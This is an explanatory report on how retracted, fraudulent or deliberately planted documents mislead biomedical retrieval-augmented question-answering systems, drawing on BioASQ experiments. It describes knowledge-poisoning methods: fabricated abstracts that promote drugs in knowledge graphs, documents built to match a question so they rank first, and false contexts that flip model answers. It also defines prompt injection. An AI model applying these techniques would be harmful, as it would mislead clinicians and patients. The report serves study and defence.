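# Misleading Medical Literature in Biomedical Question-Answering Systems

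## How biomedical systems answer questions from the literature

A biomedical question-answering system takes a question in plain language, searches the medical literature, and writes a short answer with references. Clinicians and researchers use these systems because nobody can read all of the literature. Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2023) report in *BioASQ-QA* that biomedical journals publish more than two articles a minute and that PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's public index, has over 34 million entries.

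Most of these systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program searches its evidence base, a collection of documents such as PubMed abstracts, clinical guidelines or web pages, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) then writes an answer from the results. Readers can check the answer against its sources, but the answer is no more reliable than those sources. A misleading document, meaning one whose content would lead a reader to a wrong answer, can pass through every stage even when the system works as intended. Such documents can result from honest error, fraud or a deliberate attempt to fool the system.

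### From a question to a cited answer

BioASQ, a yearly contest for biomedical question-answering systems, gives a sample question on its website, *Participants Area*: "Is rheumatoid arthritis more common in men or women?" The answer is women, and one of the passages that BioASQ attaches to the question gives a ratio of one man to three women. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) built a pipeline simple enough to illustrate with this question.

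Their evidence base holds 40,181 passages from PubMed. Software splits the passages into chunks of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring chunks overlap by 50 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk may appear whole in the next. Because abstracts are short, most fit in one chunk, and there are only 45,491 chunks in total.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of 1,536 numbers. The list, called an embedding, works as a position in a space where texts on similar matters lie close together. When the arthritis question comes in, the same model turns it into an embedding too. The retriever, the component that ranks documents by how well they match a question, compares the question's list q with each chunk's list d:

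similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The retriever passes on the "top k" highest-scoring chunks, where k is 10 here.

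That formula does not measure whether a chunk is true. A chunk on sex differences in rheumatoid arthritis will score higher than one on knee surgery, but an abstract with the ratio backwards would probably score about as high as one with the correct ratio.

Next the program assembles the prompt, the full text the language model receives, which consists of instructions, the ten numbered chunks, and the question. Bal and Puhan instruct the model to use only the chunks, to cite a chunk's number after each claim, and to reply that the evidence is insufficient if the chunks don't answer the question. Their model is GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024. For the arthritis question, it should write a sentence or two saying that women get the disease more often, followed by the numbers of the supporting chunks. For 99.2% of the questions in their dataset, no single passage contains the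 whole answer, so the model has to combine several.

Bal and Puhan ran 250 BioASQ questions through the pipeline, with and without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the answers, a circularity they acknowledge. The average score for how directly the answers addressed the question was 0.695 out of 1 with retrieval and 0.287 without. Part of that gap may come from the instructions, which told the model to decline when the documents were insufficient. Without retrieval there were no documents, so following the instructions would usually mean declining.

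Working systems usually have a more complex search stage. Many combine embeddings with BM25, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the question, which helps with drug and gene names. Many also rerank the results. In Bal and Puhan's system, a second model processes each of the 30 best candidates together with the question and keeps ten. This raised the share of relevant chunks from 0.809 to 0.852, though the margins of error overlap. *Retrieval-Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak-Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (Zhao, Mai and Anandganesh, 2026) describes a system that searches PubMed directly with several rewordings of each question, collects 60 to 100 candidate articles, and then discards most of them. On past BioASQ questions, passages beyond the second added little of the vocabulary in the experts' answers, so the final answer may rest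 on very few texts.

### BioASQ

Most experiments on misleading medical documents take their questions from BioASQ, which has run every year since 2012. Biomedical experts write the questions. Krithara and colleagues counted 21 contributors by 2023, all working at European universities, hospitals or research institutes. BioASQ now describes its question writers as coming from around the world.

An expert starts with something they needed to know in their own work and searches PubMed for it, aiming for questions that return between 10 and 60 articles. They choose enough of these articles to answer the question, mark every snippet (one or more consecutive whole sentences) that answers it fully or in part, and then write the answer. If the articles are still not enough after new searches, the expert drops the question. BioASQ uses only titles and abstracts, which leaves out the methods section,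 where a careful reader might look for problems.

The questions come in four types:

- Yes/no questions, such as whether CpG islands (stretches of DNA rich in one particular pair of bases) occur where the copying of genes begins.
- Factoid questions, which want one name, number or short phrase: which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis? The arthritis question belongs here too.
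- List questions, which want several names, such as all the drugs that inhibit an enzyme called Raf kinase.
- Summary questions, which need a short text: what is the treatment of infectious mononucleosis?

The first three types have an "exact" answer (yes, a name, or a list of names). All four have an "ideal" answer, a paragraph of at most 200 words like one an expert would write for another expert.

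The contest tests retrieval and writing separately. In Phase A, a system receives only the questions and returns up to ten articles and ten snippets for each. In Phase A+, it answers the questions from material it retrieved. In Phase B, the organisers release the articles and snippets that the experts chose, known as the gold set, and the system answers again with access to them. The gap between a system's A+ and B scores therefore roughly measures how much imperfect search lowers its score. Teams have 24 hours for each phase.

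BioASQ has a different official measure for each kind of output. It scores articles by mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when a system places gold articles near the top of its list. It scores snippets by F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the returned material that is correct and recall (R) is the share of the correct material that the system returned. BioASQ counts overlapping characters for snippets and matching names for list answers.

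For yes/no questions, the contest uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", because accuracy can hide poor performance on one of the two answers. In one batch reported in *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025), five entries got 65% of the yes/no questions right but had a macro F1 of only 0.39, the same score a system would get by giving one answer to all 17 questions.

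Factoid answers may list up to five candidates in order. A correct first candidate scores 1, a correct second 1/2, a correct third 1/3, and so on; the average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank. The experts mark ideal answers from 1 to 5 for completeness, relevance, repetition and readability. BioASQ warns on its results page that a good score on ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts word sequences shared with the reference answer, doesn't always mean good marks from the experts.

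The BioASQ question-answering contest had three teams in its first round in 2013 (Tsatsaronis, Balikas and colleagues, 2015, *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering competition*). In 2026, 45 teams made 821 submissions for 280 new questions in four batches (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of BioASQ 2026*). Including earlier years, there are now 6,009 questions, with an average of about ten linked articles and 14 snippets each. The table shows the best scores in the four 2026 batches.

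| Question type | Questions to date | Official measure for exact answers | Best scores, Phase B | Best scores, Phase A+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1,606 | Macro F1 | 1.000 in every batch | 0.935 to 1.000 |
| Factoid | 1,766 | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.400 to 0.588 | 0.400 to 0.529 |
| List | 1,201 | F1 | 0.361 to 0.654 | 0.234 to 0.484 |
| Summary | 1,436 | None (ideal answer only) | – | – |

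The best systems have almost no room to improve on yes/no questions, even when they have to find their own articles. Each batch has only 11 to 21 yes/no questions, and the two A+ scores below 1.000 are about what a single wrong answer would produce. On list questions, however, the top score in every batch was lower when systems had to find their own articles.

Search scores look low. The best MAP per batch ranged from 0.211 to 0.283 in 2026. *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025) reports a range of 0.180 to 0.442 a year earlier, with 46 teams and 340 questions. The organisers suggest that scores dropped because experts new to BioASQ, whose work does not appear in the training data, wrote 64% of the 2026 questions. These figures are also provisional. Experts now select only enough articles to support an answer, three to five per question in the 2026 test batches,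 and add other relevant ones after reviewing what the systems returned. Until then, a system gets no credit for a relevant article that the expert did not select.

### Scoring assumes sound literature

BioASQ's standard scoring assumes that the articles are right. In its guidelines, the gold articles are described as "correct", and experts are asked to base their answers on the snippets they selected "rather than personal experience", as Krithara and colleagues put it. Experts also avoid controversial questions and ones without a clear answer in the literature. These rules make sense for a contest about search and summary. But if a fabricated abstract got into the gold set, a system would earn full marks for repeating it accurately and lose marks for distrusting it.

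Some evidence suggests that the assumption is harmless in ordinary use. For six years, BioASQ gave a few of its questions to a second expert, who did a new search. The articles and snippets the two experts chose overlapped poorly, with F1 under 50%, but their ideal answers agreed closely. When the literature is sound and mostly consistent, it matters little which articles a system finds, but this result offers no such reassurance when some of the articles are false.

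Automatic measures for RAG systems also fail to detect misled answers. In Bal and Puhan's experiment, "faithfulness" measures how well the retrieved text supports the claims in an answer. Their pipeline scored about 0.90, while the same model with no documents scored 0.978 because it had no retrieved text to contradict. None of their four measures checks whether the final answer is right. Researchers who study misleading documents have had to devise separate counts of misled answers.

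### Four problems that get mixed up

A wrong answer to the arthritis question could have several causes, and the literature on AI security doesn't always distinguish them. For instance, *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) moves from medical misinformation in a system's knowledge base to misinformation in its training data within two sentences, as if they were one attack, although they require different remedies.

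The model may introduce an error when writing the answer, even if the retrieved literature is sound. For example, it may write "men" when every retrieved passage refers to women, or cite a study that does not exist. Such plausible but false statements are usually called hallucinations. Retrieval reduces them but does not eliminate them, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025).

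A language model can also learn falsehoods during training. It acquires its general knowledge from vast amounts of text, and someone who plants false statements in that text can change what the model produces. This attack is called training-data poisoning. Correcting the evidence base does not fix it, because the falsehood is in the model itself and can appear in an answer even when the system retrieves nothing.

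A retrieved document can also contain hidden instructions, meant for the model rather than a human reader, to ignore the other sources or give a particular reply. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The surrounding medical content may be entirely accurate. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) has separate classes for poisoning and prompt injection, according to the summary in the OECD's *Policy Navigator*. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also separates malicious content in the document collection from instructions that arrive through retrieved text, though it lists attacks that combine a planted passage with a hijacked prompt. *MIRAGE* (2025), an experiment on planted documents, reports prompt injection separately in its BioASQ results.

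The remaining case, and the subject of the rest of this report, is false content. Suppose an abstract wrongly gives the ratio as three men to one woman. The abstract contains no hidden commands, and the model may be working correctly. The retriever ranks the abstract highly because it is relevant, the model reports it accurately, and the citation leads to a real document that supports the claim. Security papers tend to use the term "knowledge poisoning", which implies an attacker, but the pipeline handles honest mistakes and ordinary research fraud in the same way. To study the effect, researchers add a misleading document to the evidence base or place it directly in the prompt. This is also called injection, although it involves no hidden instructions.

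## How misleading papers enter the evidence base and get retrieved

An abstract that gives the arthritis ratio backwards can mislead a question-answering system only after it enters a collection that the system searches. Most of the misleading papers that researchers have traced got there through normal publication. A journal accepted them, PubMed or another index listed them, and other scientists cited them. Deliberately planted papers are much rarer among the known cases, though they are easier to study.

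### Retracted papers and outdated findings

A journal that concludes a paper is unreliable can retract it by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on the findings. The paper usually stays online, and PubMed keeps its record but labels it "Retracted Publication". A clinician who opens the record will see the label, but a question-answering system may not have it, for example if its developers copied only titles and abstracts or made their copy before the retraction.

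Retractions are also slow. In rheumatology, the median time from publication to retraction was 18 months, and 18% of retractions took more than five years, according to *Retractions in Rheumatology*. Retractions for misconduct took a median of 18 months, compared with 13 for data errors. A filter that relies on retraction notices cannot catch a paper before its notice appears.

Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). They first used keywords to ask each tool for an overview of the article's topic and for relevant articles. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning in 2 of the 15 cases, ChatGPT (versions 4 and 5) and Gemini in 3 each, and Claude and Perplexity in 6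 each. Tools built for research did no better, with ScienceOS and Consensus each including 6 of the retracted articles and SciSpace 8.

The team then asked each tool to summarise the article, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five tasks right for 8 of the 15 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus didn't get all five right for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some research tools use their own databases and seldom update them from PubMed or from Crossmark, a service through which publishers announce corrections and retractions. They examined OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, separately because it covered only some of the articles. It gave good overviews but was poor at recognising retracted papers.

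Fifteen articles is a small sample, and some are more misleading than others. One is Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, notorious for its supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Another is a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted in 2018 because of flaws in how the trial assigned participants to diets. The journal published a corrected analysis at the same time, with much the same conclusion. Citing the 2013 version without a warning is therefore a mistake, but one that won't seriously mislead readers about the diet.

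The form of the question greatly affects whether a system uses retracted papers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test of three chatbots, using one question drawn from each of 93 retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek based one. Aaron Tay, a librarian who tests academic search tools, got a similar result when he turned the title of a retracted paper into a question. He reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that the systems retrieved and summarised the paper, though some flagged the retraction. MIT Technology Review used questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to the extract on beSpacific, Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17.

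These are close to worst cases. A question drawn from a particular paper makes that paper the best match in the literature, whereas many sound papers will usually match a clinician's question. But specific questions do come up in ordinary use. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, October 2026) describes asking ChatGPT for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a receptor on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", but the journal had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data. A single example can't give a rate, but it shows the problem in a product that people were using two months ago.

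A language model can't be expected to detect a retraction from an abstract, because the abstract usually stays the same after the paper is retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models classified 82%, 84% and 88% of these articles as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. There were only 28 false alarms among 34,070 articles in good standing. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 online chatbots were also unreliable at finding retracted papers in a list of references, and the same prompt could produce different results. A system therefore needs to look up each paper's retraction status,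 which is one of the screening methods discussed later.

Some misleading papers will never be retracted because nobody did anything wrong. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease. In 2002, a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found more heart disease among women taking combined hormones than among those taking a placebo. The older abstracts are still in PubMed and match questions about hormones and the heart. Unless a system accounts for dates and study design, it may retrieve the older studies and miss the trial.

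### Paper mills

Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce fake or very poor manuscripts and sell places on the author list. Their papers enter PubMed the same way as any others. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal *Bioengineered*, published by Taylor & Francis, retracted 119 papers in October 2026 amid an investigation into suspected mill activity. Clarivate, the company behind the citation index Web of Science, had put the journal on hold in 2024 and removed it from the index in May 2025. Anyone relying only on retraction notices would have had to wait another 17 months for a warning about these 119 papers.

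The number of undetected mill papers may be far larger. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in January 2026, describes software that flags cancer papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of retracted mill papers. The software flagged 261,245 papers from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87% of all original cancer research. The annual share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

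A flag means that a paper's wording resembles that of paper-mill papers, but it doesn't prove fraud. Honest authors who write in a formulaic style could trigger one, and a paper-mill paper may still state something true. But if a substantial share of the flagged papers are fake, a system that searches the cancer literature will regularly retrieve some of them. No one has measured how often this changes an answer.

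Restricting a system to clinical guidelines would remove most of these papers, but perhaps not their influence. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one co-author who listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected paper mill, as an affiliation. The analysis found that clinical guidelines, patents and policy documents frequently cited these papers. Guidelines cite many papers as background, so a citation doesn't mean that a guideline's advice depends on the paper. If the advice does depend on it, however, the question-answering system would retrieve only the guideline, and checking the retrieved sources for retractions would miss the paper.

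### Bixonimania, an invented disease

The best-known deliberate fake is bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by screens and blue light. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up to show her students how information travels from the web into a chatbot. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts about it on Medium and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

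The team made the preprints easy to recognize as fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and he worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The text stated, "This entire paper is made up." The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she had expected some kind of filter to stop the preprints.

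By April 2024, the invented disease had appeared in answers from several chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which cites a report in *Nature*. Some of the questions named the disease, while others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

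Popular accounts have made the result sound worse than it was. The full headline of *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* says that ChatGPT diagnosed it "to thousands", and a viral thread said 40 million, which is an estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day. Neither figure counts bixonimania diagnoses. In the conversations that Osmanovic Thunström describes, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. A patient with sore eyes would probably have stopped asking long before that.

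It is also unclear how the fake got into the chatbots' answers. Osmanovic Thunström designed the exercise around training data, the route simulated in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*. But the chatbots were repeating the claim within months, and Copilot searches the web while it answers, so at least some of the answers may have come from retrieval. The published accounts don't separate the two routes, which weakens the case as evidence about retrieval.

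Three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the fake work in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. This is more worrying for systems that search only journals, because PubMed covers *Cureus* and a claim that began in a blog post could now reach them. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she gives no measurements. *Cureus* retracted the paper after the hoax became public, and the preprint server took down both preprints.

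### Fabricated abstracts in a knowledge graph

Bixonimania had no real literature to compete with. Yang, Xu and colleagues ran a harder test in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024). They examined whether one fabricated abstract could make a difference among 3,818,528 real papers.

One study examined knowledge graphs, networks that researchers use to look for new uses for drugs. Software reads each abstract and extracts relations, such as "drug A treats disease B". Each relation becomes a link between two nodes. The nodes in this study were 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. A second program gives each node an embedding and ranks drugs by how close their embeddings are to a disease's.

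The team tested these stages one at a time. First they skipped the abstract and added a single false link to the finished graph. Before the change, 1.9% of the drugs they wanted to promote ranked in the top ten for the target disease. Afterwards 64.3% did, and 48.2% ranked first.

The researchers next tested whether a fake abstract could produce such a link. They took real abstracts, swapped in the names of a drug and a disease that had no link in the graph, and ran four relation-extraction programs on the results. Each program accepted at least 30% of the 2,000 pairs. When the team replaced 60% of the words at random, which turned the abstracts into near-nonsense, the programs still accepted at least 20%. The programs evidently relied on the two names and a few cues around them, and little on whether the text made sense.

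Finally, the team used language models to write fluent fake abstracts and added them one at a time. For 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs, a single abstract was enough to move the pair from the top 1,000 into the top ten. The effect shrank when a strict filter removed suspicious links. A GPT-4-based checker helped less, missing 78.2% of the fake abstracts even on a stringent setting.

Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, which makes sense because a drug with few papers has few real links to outweigh a false one. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to manipulate. The team also built two graphs of equal size, one from peer-reviewed articles and one from bioRxiv preprints. The preprint graph was more vulnerable in most comparisons, which the team attributed to the lower quality of its papers.

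This was a laboratory experiment in which the researchers added their abstracts to a private copy of the literature, so they never had to get one published. The output was also a ranked list of drugs for scientists to investigate rather than an answer for a clinician. Some newer question-answering systems do retrieve from graphs, though. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), a study outside medicine, changed the answers to chosen questions in 93.1% of attempts by altering 48 of 94,496 words.

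### How hard it is to get in

The barriers to a false paper depend on the collection. To enter PubMed, it generally has to pass a journal's peer review, and the journal has to meet the National Library of Medicine's standards. The library doesn't check the findings of individual papers. PubMed also lists some preprints, mainly of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

Preprint servers screen submissions but don't send them to reviewers. Osmanovic Thunström calls preprints academia's "tabloids" because, she says, anything can end up there. That is an exaggeration, but her own two papers are good evidence for her point. The open web has hardly any barrier, since anyone can start a blog.

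A hospital's own collection of protocols, reports and images is closed to outsiders, so the danger comes from staff, contractors or automatic feeds that add material. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, simulated a "semi-open" hospital system, in which an attacker can't access the database directly but can add entries through its regular updates. The simulation doesn't show how many hospitals run their systems this way.

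| Collection | Main barrier | Observed in real use | Shown only in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Journal peer review and the library's standards for journals | Retracted papers and suspected paper-mill products | Fabricated abstracts added to private copies |
| Preprint servers | Basic screening | Two bixonimania preprints | Greater vulnerability of a graph built from preprints |
| Hospital collection | Staff access and control over updates | – | False image and report pairs added through updates |
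| Open web | Almost none | Two bixonimania blog posts | – |

The tools that clinicians use have mostly moved towards more tightly controlled sources. In 2025 OpenEvidence announced agreements to use content from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's family of journals. Wolters Kluwer says that its UpToDate Expert AI answers from the expert-written articles in UpToDate, its clinical reference. General chatbots with web search, by contrast, can draw on almost anything online.

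A narrower collection would have kept out the bixonimania blog posts. It offers less protection against errors in prestigious journals, since the Mediterranean diet trial appeared in the *New England Journal* and Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet*. It also wouldn't stop a model from misreading a sound paper. University of Wisconsin researchers found that OpenEvidence could misread research and give a dangerously high drug dose, according to UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). A clinician who sees a wrong dose can't easily tell whether the error came from the paper or the model.

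### Why a false document can rank highly

A misleading paper in the collection is retrieved only if it scores higher than other papers. The retriever's score doesn't account for truth, so an ordinary bad paper isn't ranked lower for being wrong. If it addresses the exact question, it may rank above better papers, as the retracted stem-cell papers often seem to have done.

Someone who designs a document to match a question can do much better than that. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much better in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They used three collections: about 126,000 passages from medical textbooks, 301,000 from the clinical reference StatPearls, and 2 million PubMed abstracts. They combined these with five sets of medical questions,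 including 618 yes/no questions from BioASQ, and with three retrievers: Contriever, which is general-purpose, SPECTER, which was built for scientific papers, and MedCPT, which was built for biomedicine.

Each planted document closely matched one question and also contained other content the team chose. The team used five kinds of content, including made-up patient details and made-up diagnostic information, so the full experiment had 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 combinations. The team counted a planted document as a success if it ranked first or second in the results for its question.

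The retrieval success rate ranged from 0.58 to 1.0. The table gives the BioASQ results, with each range covering the five kinds of content.

| Collection | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 0.93–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.60–0.64 |
| StatPearls | 0.86–0.92 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.58–0.61 |
| PubMed | 0.81–0.92 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.58–0.60 |

In Xian and colleagues' tests on BioASQ, Contriever ranked the planted document in the top two about 60% of the time. The biomedical retriever, MedCPT, did so at least 81% of the time, so its specialist training gave no protection here. This gap doesn't quite fit their conclusion that the weakness is similar across retrievers. The document's content made little difference, even when it was unrelated to the question.

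Why doesn't irrelevant material push the document down the ranking? Call the question's embedding q and the planted document's embedding d. The team found that the extra content shifts the embedding in a direction v that is roughly at right angles to q:

d ≈ q + v, with q · v ≈ 0

These retrievers score documents by the inner product, the top half of the cosine formula. The score is then

q · d ≈ q · q + q · v ≈ q · q

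which is about what the question would score against itself. The extra content costs the document almost nothing.

Genuine passages score much lower than a copy of the question would. For BioASQ questions and Contriever, the five best textbook passages had an average inner product of 1.02 with the question, while the question's inner product with itself averaged 4.4. The typical angle between a question and a good passage was 72 degrees. Textbook authors are explaining a subject and have no reason to write in the form of a question, which may explain the gap. A document designed to match the question can easily outscore these passages.

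A retriever that uses the full cosine, like the one in Bal and Puhan's pipeline, would penalise the extra content somewhat because it divides by the length of d, but the penalty may be too small. If v is as long as q, the cosine drops from 1 to about 0.71, which is still well above the 0.31 for an angle of 72 degrees.

An attacker wouldn't need to know a user's exact words. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the planted documents still reached the top two results about 80% of the time in most settings. The team also had GPT-4 write 100 questions that doctors might ask and repeated the experiment on the PubMed collection with Contriever, where the average success rate was about 92%.

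These figures are not a good estimate of the risk to a working system. Most importantly, Xian and colleagues assumed they could add documents to PubMed because it is publicly accessible. Public access does not let people add records directly, and a document with stray patient details in it would have trouble getting past most peer reviewers. Their PubMed collection was also a random sample of 2 million abstracts out of 23 million, so the planted documents competed with fewer others than they would in the full index. Finally, the experiment measured only whether a document was retrieved, not whether the model's answer relied on it. Later BioASQ experiments, discussed below, test how more plausible false documents affect the answer. Xian and colleagues also built a detector for their own planted documents, which is covered with the other screening methods.

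### Systems that retrieve images

Some medical systems retrieve X-rays or tissue images together with their written reports. The evidence on these systems also comes from laboratory experiments. In the simulated hospital system, Zuo and colleagues lowered the F1 score of answers about chest X-rays by up to 27.66%, and pairs with contradictory images and reports lowered it most.

That attack required a way to insert material into the collection but no access to the model. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assumed that the attacker didn't know the users' questions either. They tested five models on five datasets and replaced or added fewer than 1% of the entries. Models often corrected blatant medical errors, so the misleading reports had to be clinically plausible to have much effect. On one set of yes/no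 questions about chest X-rays, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time without retrieval, about 90% with a clean collection, and 78% with a poisoned collection and one of the retrievers.

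## BioASQ tests in which the model is handed false evidence

Xian and colleagues measured only retrieval. The simplest way to test whether a language model then relies on a false document is to put the text directly into the prompt. Bondarenko and Viehweger published an early controlled test of this kind on BioASQ in October 2024.

### The same questions under three conditions

The tests used 1,350 yes/no questions and 1,050 free-form questions, which the model answers in its own words. The four models were Google's Gemma 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mixtral. Llama was the largest, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Gemma had 9 billion.

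Each of the four models answered the questions with no context, then with correct snippets from BioASQ, and then with a rewritten, false context that supported a wrong answer. All four models also wrote false contexts, and each was tested on all four sets, including its own, for a total of 16 pairings of writer and reader. Bondarenko and Viehweger call this use of false context "prompt injection", though the text contained no hidden commands.

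The table gives the share of correct answers. Each figure is the plain average of the yes/no and free-form scores.

| What the model received | Gemma 2 | Mixtral | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.651 | 0.631 |
| Correct snippets | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.794 |
| False context written by Gemma 2 | 0.290 | 0.257 | 0.277 | 0.295 |
| False context written by Mixtral | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.229 | 0.289 |
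| False context written by Llama 3.1 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| False context written by GPT-4o-mini | 0.126 | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.132 |
| Average over the four false contexts | 0.174 | 0.157 | 0.170 | 0.191 |

Correct snippets helped every model and nearly eliminated the differences between them. Llama's lead over Mixtral fell from 11 percentage points without context to two with the snippets. All four models did far worse with false context than with no context.

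The yes/no scores in these averages show more clearly than the free-form scores that the models followed the false text. Random guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, but under false context the four models got between 20% and 24% right, and only 4% to 6% when Llama had written the text. Scores that far below chance mean that the models usually gave the answer the false text supported. Free-form accuracy also fell, from between 0.35 and 0.44 without context to between 0.12 and 0.14, but a wrong free-form answer may not be the planted one.

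In many of these cases the model would have answered correctly if left alone. Without any context, the four models got between 72% and 86% of the yes/no questions right. Newer models also know many of the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, gave models 1,519 BioASQ yes/no questions with damaged or missing evidence and measured how much of their advantage over guessing remained:

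R = 100 × (score with damaged evidence − chance) / (score with intact evidence − chance)

Without evidence, the models kept 64% to 89% of that advantage over chance. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 in the 2024 test, with chance at 0.5, gives 100 × (0.861 − 0.5) / (0.951 − 0.5), or 80%. When false evidence misleads a model on a BioASQ yes/no question, it therefore often displaces a correct answer the model would have given without evidence, and only sometimes fills a gap in the model's knowledge.

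### Reading the original table

The table in the 2024 paper is easy to misread because each row contains two kinds of results. The first cells give the row model's own accuracy without context and with correct snippets. The remaining cells give the accuracy of the model named in each column when it is given false context written by the row model. For example, the 0.038 in Llama's row and Gemma's column is Gemma's accuracy with false context written by Llama.

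The abstract seems to confuse Llama's results as an adversary with its results as the model tested. It names Llama as the most effective adversary, with accuracy drops of up to 0.48 from the no-context answers and 0.63 from the answers with correct snippets. Those numbers are Llama's own average losses when it was the model tested (0.651 − 0.170 = 0.481 and 0.802 − 0.170 = 0.632). Llama's text caused larger losses in the four models that read it, whose accuracy fell on average by 0.56 from the no-context level and by 0.75 from the level with correct snippets.

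Mixtral's published attack success rate (ASR) of 0.834 is inconsistent with its reported accuracy. Bondarenko and Viehweger define ASR as the share of cases in which a model answers correctly without context and wrongly with the false context. Mixtral got 71.5% of the yes/no questions right without context and 4.0% with Llama's text. Its ASR must therefore be at least 0.94 if the denominator is the questions it first got right, or at most 0.715 if the denominator is all questions.

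The yes/no values become possible if the denominator is all questions and the no-context accuracy is that of the model named in the row. Perhaps the calculation used the wrong model's answers, or perhaps the rows and columns are swapped, so that the rows are the models tested. The paper's column headings, caption and discussion all support the reading given above, and the table here follows it. A swap would leave the average over all 16 pairings at 0.17, so the main finding would not change. But Llama would then be the model most easily misled rather than the best writer of false context, with an accuracy of 0.04 under false context against 0.28 for Gemma. Comparisons between individual models are therefore much less reliable than the overall fall.

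### Which model resisted best

Even with the table taken as labelled, the answer depends on the measure:

- GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy under false context, at 0.191.
- Mixtral lost the least compared with its no-context answers, at 0.385.
- GPT-4o-mini lost the least compared with its answers from correct snippets, at 0.603.
- Llama had the lowest published average ASR, at 0.618.

Mixtral had the smallest drop in accuracy under false context, mostly because its accuracy without context was already the lowest of any model and had less room to fall. Its accuracy under false context was also the lowest. A model that answered every question wrong without context would rank first on this measure, because its accuracy could not fall any further.

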